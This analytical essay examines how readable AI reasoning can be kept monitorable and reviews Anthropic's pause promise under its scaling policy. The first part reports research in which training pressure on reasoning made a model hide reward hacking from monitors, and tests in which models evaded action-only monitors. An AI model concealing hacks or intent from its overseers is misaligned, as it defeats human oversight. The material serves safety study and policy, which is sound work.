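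OpenAI argued that the grading had probably done little harm, and gave Redwood Research an early draft to examine. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes two main pieces of evidence. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave, and a general monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its score unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

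Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small for OpenAI's measurements to detect. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of the affected trajectories, or about 15 in every million trajectories overall, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, and the monitorability score would not change because the rest of its reasoning would look the same.

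Even such a small share can matter because training runs are large. The reviewer guesses that this run might have used ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict 1 per cent of the time, which OpenAI's measurements could not rule out, up to 1.5 billion tokens of training would have been affected. Almost no published experiment on how quickly such pressure damages reasoning has had that many affected tokens. OpenAI's own experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than the released models had, mostly found no substantial change. But they tested properties of the reasoning other than a model's rare mentions of its own bad aims, which may be more sensitive.

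The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3 per cent that training had suppressed evidence of this kind. If it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. But developers would have lost an early warning that the model had bad aims, and might train later models on its outputs without knowing about those aims.

Google measured clearer damage in a much smaller run that was not part of any released model. It analysed the run to estimate the effect of training that puts direct pressure on a model's reasoning. According to a passage Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words about reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs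 in the solutions track the true number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Mentions of hacking stayed about constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from grading, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

Anyone watching only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. The share of exposed episodes, the figure Anthropic and OpenAI gave, is therefore a poor guide to harm by itself. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores OpenAI's graders gave, while the pressure in Google's run was strong enough to cut mentions of hacking by more than half. A useful disclosure would include what the grader rewarded and how much the reasoning changed its scores.

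Still, Redwood warns campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading. Redwood finds it very plausible that spillover from training on outputs, and the practice of training new models on old models' text, do more damage than these small accidents.

### The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is the performance or efficiency a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. It is small today because no latent-reasoning architecture is known to beat the best models that reason in text. Nobody can measure how large the tax will become until one does.

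In 2025 a co-author of a policy paper on preserving readable reasoning asked an informal sample of technical people in AI safety how efficient latent reasoning would be, compared with readable reasoning, by the time AI matched people across most kinds of work. The median guess was ten times as efficient, but the answers varied hugely. The co-author guessed that coordination would fail if the advantage was more than about threefold.

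Both numbers are guesses, but it helps to convert them into time. If the computing power a developer can afford triples every year, a threefold advantage equals one year of growth and a tenfold advantage equals a little over two. An advantage of only 1.3 times would equal about three months, enough to change the order of the leading American companies. A threefold limit therefore looks too high for voluntary restraint, though it may be about right for a rule that binds every company.

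The same co-author was unsure whether preserving readable reasoning for a short time would do good. It would give people a few more years of insight into how AI systems work, and they could study the better-understood systems, use them for sensitive safety research, or run them under close supervision. But if companies then abandoned this restraint, they might rush to apply all their computing power to architectures they had avoided, and capabilities could jump. The co-author leaned towards preservation, but less confidently than at the start of the project.

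Both sides of this argument depend on how much more efficient latent reasoning is than readable reasoning. If it is only 1.5 times as efficient, companies can be persuaded fairly easily to do without it, and the jump when they do adopt it is worth four or five months of growth in computing power. If it is ten times as efficient, the jump would be dangerous, but a voluntary restraint would probably collapse before much unused capability had accumulated. The worst case requires both a large advantage and a restraint that holds for years and then fails all at once. A law that a new government repeals overnight fits that description much better than a voluntary promise does, so a law requiring readable reasoning should include a gradual phase-out from the start.

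### Ways to preserve it

The mildest proposal comes from Korbak and colleagues, who ask developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. If a model's reasoning becomes less readable during training, its developer might go back to an earlier version. A developer might also accept a small loss of readability if a new way of grading the reasoning greatly improved alignment. The proposal leaves room for better methods, and because it sets no fixed line, no single breach can discredit it. However, outsiders cannot tell whether a company weighed the results seriously or at all.

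Companies could go further and jointly commit to keeping reasoning readable. No company would then have to fear being the only one to give up efficiency, and such a commitment is feasible while the loss is small. However, an agreement to avoid a more efficient design could attract an antitrust claim, and even a lawful agreement would be hard to police because architecture is among companies' most closely guarded secrets.

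Governments could buy only models whose reasoning meets a readability standard. Officials can often do this without a new law. But a company could sell the government a readable model and use one with latent reasoning for its own research, where some of the most serious risks arise.

Regulation reaches further because it can cover every sufficiently advanced model in a country, including those a company never sells. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), written after a summer of incidents with AI agents, argues that developers must not make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinize, since AI that cannot be monitored undermines accountability. The usual objections are that research would move abroad or that foreign rivals would pull ahead. If those fears are realistic, a national rule needs the support of an international agreement. Such an agreement would be difficult to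 reach, but it might appeal to the American and Chinese governments if both wanted to be able to monitor their own systems. A rule that requires today's form of chain of thought could also block a safer method, which is why Korbak and colleagues warn against unconditional commitments.

Disclosure is less burdensome than all but the mildest of these. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report regularly, perhaps every six months, on how monitorable their models are, and to let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. It covers internal models and research prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood includes prototypes because a company can abandon an architecture more easily before building products on it.

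Companies would also track the opaque serial depth of their architectures, which is roughly the number of sequential steps a model can perform before anything has to pass through readable text. Google DeepMind had already used this measure. A company could report it as a multiple of the depth of a freely downloadable model, without publishing its own design. Redwood thinks outsiders could verify the figure through employee interviews and a whistleblowing channel, without seeing the architecture. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would change its mind, and how it trades off performance against monitorability.

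Depth measures what an architecture permits, but a model may use much less of that depth or learn to use it better. Measuring depth would also have missed most of what AISI found in 2026 if the models were ordinary Transformers. Redwood therefore suggests also comparing a model's gains on tasks done without written reasoning with its overall gains. Six months is a long time between reports when METR's time horizons roughly triple in that period. This makes Redwood's suggestion of an extra report whenever a new architecture greatly increases depth important to the scheme.

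Companies can start disclosing without asking rivals to give up anything. Disclosure doesn't prevent anyone from adopting a latent architecture, but the stronger measures depend on it, because regulators and purchasing offices can't enforce a readability standard that nobody measures.

### Working through the decision

For this case, readable reasoning ends when a monitor that reads a leading model's reasoning misses most of the sabotage that evaluators plant. The hazard rate combines the chance that companies drop the practice with the chance that reasoning becomes less readable without their choosing to drop it. Suppose the first is 4 per cent a month, roughly the rate at which companies weakened their commitments to pause, and the second is 3 per cent a month. A joint commitment to avoid latent architectures would halve the first chance without changing the second.

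The replacement is interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal numbers. Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that it would need further breakthroughs before people could rely on it to oversee AI agents. We can assume it has a 2 per cent chance of becoming ready each month. It should count as ready only if it works on the next architecture, because a method that works on models that reason in text may fail on models that don't. Developers would also have to avoid using it in their graders, since training against an interpretability tool spoils it in the same way.

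The remaining values are the invented ones from the earlier example: 100 for a successful handover, 1 for each month of protection, 10 for the harm of a rebound and 5 for the resources the defence uses. A rebound happens only if companies break the commitment, because decay doesn't free them to do anything they were holding back from doing.

Without a defence, the three monthly chances add up to 9 per cent. Interpretability arrives first 22 per cent of the time, the average wait is 11.1 months, and the score is 33.3. With a defence, the chances add up to 7 per cent. The defence scores 28.6 for the handover and 14.3 for the months of protection, then loses 2.9 for the rebound and 5 for the resources it uses, which leaves 35.0. That is only 1.7 points higher than the score without a defence, so modest changes to the inputs would reverse the result.

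| Change to the assumptions | Do nothing | Defend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| No decay | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Decay of 4% a month | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Decay of 10% a month | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Companies drop the practice at 10% a month, and the defence lowers this only to 9% | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| A law lowers the companies' rate to 1% | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Interpretability has a 0.5% chance a month | 20.0 | 18.6 |
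| Interpretability has a 4% chance a month | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| Harm from a rebound is 30 | 33.3 | 29.3 |

The comparison is very sensitive to the decay rate. With no decay, the defence would be clearly worthwhile, but an increase from 3 to 4 per cent a month is enough to eliminate its advantage. AISI's results suggest that the true rate is rising. The efficiency gain from latent reasoning matters about as much, because a tenfold gain would give results similar to the row in which companies hardly respond to the defence. Interpretability affects the comparison less than one might expect, because a quicker replacement raises both scores.

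Interpretability matters more as a competing use of the same effort. If the people who would have organised the joint commitment could instead raise interpretability's monthly chance from 2 to 3 per cent, that would also score 35.0, and raising it to 4 per cent would score 40.5. A funder who can find good interpretability researchers who need money should probably fund them before funding a campaign against latent architectures.

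Preventing accidental grading is a much easier decision. Suppose that such errors account for one of the three percentage points of decay, and that automatic checks halve that loss. The score for doing nothing else rises from 33.3 to 35.3, so the checks are worthwhile if the effort they require is worth less than 2 units. They take a few person-weeks at each company and create no risk of a rebound. Redwood may be right that other pressures do more damage, but the checks would be worthwhile even if their true benefit were a tenth as large.

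Disclosure helps in a different way, by showing people which row of the table applies. If decay is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent a month, defending regardless scores 40.0 on average. Finding out first, and defending only if decay is zero, scores 41.9. The difference is modest, but the disclosures would also help people estimate the monitorability tax, and regulators would need them for any later rule.

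So laboratories should install the checks and publish their measurements now, and regulators should require both. Campaigning for an industry-wide limit on latent architectures makes sense while the efficiency gain looks small and readability seems to be decaying slowly, though a law would be better than a pledge. Campaigners should not stake their reputation on the limit, because models' reasoning may become unreadable even if every company complies.

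Companies could fall back on monitoring what models do instead of what they write, though in AISI's tests recent models were also considerably better than earlier ones at evading a monitor that saw only their actions. A company could also keep its last model with readable reasoning in service for the work where sabotage would do most harm, such as safety research, even after releasing a more capable one. It would have to choose that model before readability failed, so it should begin the retreat when outside evaluators find that a monitor reading the reasoning misses a set share of planted sabotage, perhaps a quarter, in two consecutive releases. If it waits until the monitor misses most of the sabotage, the last model worth keeping may be several generations old.

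## Case: the promise to pause

Only Anthropic could end its promise to pause, whereas a model's reasoning can become unreadable even if its developer doesn't want it to. The company kept the promise for 29 months and dropped it in February 2026. Nine months later, it was holding back new models, though no promise required it to.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy was loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy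 itself and survive on its own.

Anthropic promised to pause training, delay releases, or both, whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. To notice in time, it would test the models every three months and whenever their "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power, had grown fourfold. Anthropic aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning threshold in one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

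If the alarm went off before the safeguards were ready, training would stop until they were, however long that took. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models already did. The one exception was an "extreme emergency" in which Anthropic's AI could help with the defence, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could also amend the whole policy if its board agreed, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on such changes.

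### How the exception widened

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, repeated the commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but greatly enlarged the exception to it. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

| Policy | What would let the company relax its safeguards | What it would have to do in return |
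|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | Consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another leading developer has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate |
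| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival |

In 2023 only something like a rogue state could have freed Anthropic from its promise to pause, but from October 2024 an ordinary competitor could. Anthropic's clause was also looser than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic could act on a forecast of a rival's next move, while OpenAI had to wait for a rival's release.

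Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and did not design its tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the margin with informal estimates. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

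Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, the month the company first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level came from many people misusing a model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated its safeguards than through theft. That is reasonable, but a company that relaxes a standard in the month it has to meet it will look as if it is changing the standard to suit itself. Some changes made the policy stricter, including a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and a plan for outsiders to review Anthropic's compliance about once a year.

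On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the general duty to pause. An appendix to the policy still commits the company to delaying development in two situations. If it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is when a promise to pause is hardest to keep and most likely to be needed.

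Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic now has to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the duty to pause had not returned.

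### What 29 months bought

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said the earlier policy had led to stronger safeguards, encouraged other companies to adopt similar frameworks and influenced several laws.

The claim about safeguards has the most detailed evidence, though nearly all of it comes from inside the company. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The main addition was a set of classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required protection against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its rules.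 Engineers then had to build the classifiers into products, other staff had to deal with customers the classifiers blocked by mistake, and companies that resell Anthropic's models had to run the classifiers too. By his account, many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very similar to the RSP. He is much less sure the result was worth the effort, which makes his testimony more credible. He also thinks the effect on security was mixed. The policy prompted Anthropic to build up its security faster, but much of the work went into a few measures, such as limiting how quickly data can leave the company's network, and he doubts that all of this was the best use of effort.

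Outsiders confirm that the frameworks spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of Anthropic's. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI. They write that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, whose code of practice sets out the details. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi, one of the policy's sharpest critics, accepts that it led OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks and that the two American laws took up the idea.

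It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without Anthropic. METR, then called ARC Evals, was already developing the idea with Karnofsky's help, and it advised on the first version of the RSP. Anthropic also cited policy proposals then emerging in Britain, Europe and the United States. Governments sought such frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The RSP brought the other frameworks forward by eight months at most if the summit would have gone the same way without Anthropic, but it achieved a good deal more if Anthropic's example shaped what governments asked for there. Nobody can choose between these estimates with much confidence.

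Even on a generous estimate, most of the influence came from the framework rather than the promise to pause. Other companies and legislators copied the practice of publishing a plan for catastrophic risk. SB 53 lets developers decide how strict their frameworks are, and may discourage firm promises because it requires companies to follow what they publish. Karnofsky concedes that regulation has not come close to requiring pauses or specific, ambitious safeguards.

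A commenter on his post disagreed, citing the European code of practice. Developers who follow it may go ahead with a model only if they judge its "systemic risks" acceptable. This rule comes closest to a legal replacement for Anthropic's promise, and Karnofsky's statement is too sweeping if it includes Europe. But the company itself first decides what is acceptable. By February 2026, the law covered much of what the RSP had required on disclosure but little of what it had required on pausing.

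### Why Anthropic gave it up

The policy assumed that tests would show when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence of high risk nine months after activating ASL-3. The company had hoped to persuade governments and rivals to act by pointing to the moment when a model crossed a threshold, but that moment was too hard to identify.

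Governments were also moving slowly. Anthropic had expected from the start that it could not provide the strongest safeguards alone, and had hoped to coordinate with governments by the time it needed them. But by 2026, it argued, government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Its next levels of safeguards would probably have had to stop state-backed hackers from stealing its models. The research organisation RAND had said that the highest standard of protection was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of its policy.

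Karnofsky's fuller argument is that an unreachable requirement can bias the people who have to judge whether it applies. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to meet the security requirements by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that no model had crossed a threshold.

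A mild example came two weeks before the repeal. Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that reaching it was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the decision relied on more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to write a detailed case for the model's safety and to have its existing security standard in place. The company would have been much more tempted to see no problem at the next threshold, where crossing might have meant a pause of several years.

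Karnofsky prefers targets that are "ambitious but achievable". He wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", because he expects very burdensome safety measures that achieve little to provoke a backlash. He also thinks a company that paused alone would have looked "deluded and over-alarmist" given the politics of early 2026, and its rivals would have found it easier to raise money and recruit.

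Karnofsky denies that Anthropic was defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. He says some companies just behind the leaders, which he does not name, would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, repeated interaction cannot sustain cooperation with them, because a company that prefers winning the race to any shared restraint loses nothing it values when restraint breaks down. But the claim is hard to check without names, and Karnofsky works for a company that gains commercially from the conclusion. One commenter complained that hardly anyone in the discussion had mentioned this conflict of interest.

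Another commenter raised a better objection. Anthropic's case depends on a distinction between cautious and incautious developers, but a developer is cautious only if it acts cautiously. If the cautious company moves as fast as the incautious one, the distinction disappears. Karnofsky could reply that a company can move at the same speed with better safeguards, and Anthropic did keep its ASL-3 protections. But that reply works only for safeguards that take little time.

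The argument about incentives is the most convincing, but it does not show that Anthropic had to remove the duty altogether. A fixed pause of, say, two months would also have made staff less tempted to deny that a threshold had been crossed.

Anthropic also had to choose when to drop the promise. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise until that happened and then invoked the exception, which would have required it to acknowledge the danger publicly and lobby for regulation. Karnofsky thinks this would not obviously have been wrong. He preferred to act early because the old requirements were distorting the company's work every day and teams could not plan around achievable and unachievable goals at once.

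### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 introduced two substitutes. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not promise to meet.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more, which they consider the best option. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

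They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since admitting to high risk in a report will cause less of an outcry than breaking a promise. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. It could, for example, have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, regardless of what its rivals did. They argue that if the root problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

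There is some evidence that the substitutes work. After an earlier safeguards report, Karnofsky noticed that colleagues considering a change would mention having to explain it in the next edition. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The system was meant to match the combined efforts of all the participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of succeeding, so this was a real test of the Roadmap. Some other goals were much easier. One, completed in April, was to launch some ambitious research projects, and another was to write an internal report. Anthropic judged all of these results itself.

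### Trust, and the signal to rivals

thezvi makes the strongest criticism of the repeal, arguing that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and that this makes future cooperation harder among laboratories and between laboratories and governments. People had decided whether to work for the company, support it or criticise it partly because of those promises. This criticism does not depend on whether pausing would have been wise.

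Karnofsky says he never considered unilateral commitments a good idea and wishes the first version had not so strongly implied them. He adds that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop commitments its rivals did not share. This was hardly true for the first 13 months, because the original policy mentioned only an extreme emergency as an exception. That policy also made the commitment explicitly, with the words "we commit to pause" in bold type on its second page.

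Staff encouraged the strict reading. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the bold passage. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied Anthropic to the mast. After the repeal, Hubinger explained that he had meant only that the policy stated the lines clearly, not that Anthropic would never move them. This is a fair reading of his words, but few people would have taken them that way at the time. Karnofsky is still surprised by how few specific examples people have given of who promised what to whom.

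Hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to repeal it, but wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise, and considered this far better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

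Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the repeal as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. In July 2026, the AI Safety Index, in which independent reviewers grade AI companies, found weaker pledges to pause at Anthropic and three rivals. This seemed to confirm the fear, but OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's repeal. If Anthropic sent a signal, it may have done so in October 2024, six months before OpenAI added that clause, when Anthropic first widened its own exception and attracted much less attention. The July finding also groups a clause that a company has never used with a repeal.

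### Restraint returns

The commitments looked weakest just before companies began to pause. OpenAI paused in August after the Hugging Face break-in and a model's "Critical" rating. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. That pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short in alignment tests.

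Amodei called for a slower pace in the same month that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. In February, Anthropic had complained that safety discussions had not yet gained meaningful traction in the federal government. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

The Accord is voluntary. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary promises. Regular outside auditing would also go further than Anthropic's policy, which requires outside review only in certain cases. But none of these steps requires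 a company to stop training a dangerous model.

Anthropic took less than two years to reach the threshold that Karnofsky had worried about. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, it said that, based on what it expected of future models, it had met its policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Version 2.2 of the policy had a very similar threshold, which required at least enough security to keep state-backed thieves from stealing the model. Under that version, Anthropic would have had to provide such security, invoke the exception or pause.

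Under the new policy, Anthropic had no such duty. Twenty days later, it announced the six-week training delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. These steps closely resemble what the company had promised in 2023, except that it chose the terms itself. In April, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Six weeks is probably too short to count, but the halt to releases could last longer.

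### A retreat, but not a planned one

By the standards of a delaying action, Anthropic did several things well. It planned to use the time to build safeguards, win over other companies and bring governments in before the hardest requirements applied. It gave up the promise before it was forced to. It had a fallback ready, publishing the first Risk Report and Roadmap with the new policy, and it kept the safeguards it had already built. In a collapse, it would have had a dangerous model without the necessary safeguards and hurriedly amended the policy just before a launch.

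Although the retreat was orderly, Anthropic had not planned it. The policy set no deadline for governments to act, and no point at which the company would change course if they did not. Its only written trigger for relaxing the rules was the exception, which Anthropic did not use. Above all, Anthropic let people who relied on the promise believe that it would hold. If it had said in 2023 that it expected to keep the promise for two or three years and needed a law by then, the same repeal would have done much less damage to trust. Saying so might also have put more pressure on legislators.

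Keeping the promise until November might have achieved more. Anthropic would have reached the threshold just as governments and rivals had started to listen, and would have had to pause or declare publicly that competition was forcing it to take unacceptable risks. But nobody could have known this in February, and the nine extra months would have led to more of the distorted judgements that Karnofsky describes. Given what he and his colleagues thought of a long pause, they would probably have repealed the promise in the autumn instead.

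The old promise contributed only a little to the restraint that followed. The Hugging Face break-in and the speed of AI progress explain the change of mood better, and the September pause was a response to an incident. The Accord's emphasis on auditors owes more to the general practice of publishing and checking safety plans than to a promise that Anthropic had already withdrawn. Anthropic paused after withdrawing the promise, so the promise was not necessary for that pause. However, the halt to releases depends on improving misuse filters of the kind that the company first built to satisfy ASL-3.

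The best case for a causal link is OpenAI's pause in August. OpenAI had a "Critical" level to apply because it had written a framework of thresholds and safeguards. It wrote that framework within months of Anthropic's. If Anthropic's example led OpenAI to write it, the most visible success of Anthropic's promise came at a competitor, six months after Anthropic dropped the promise.
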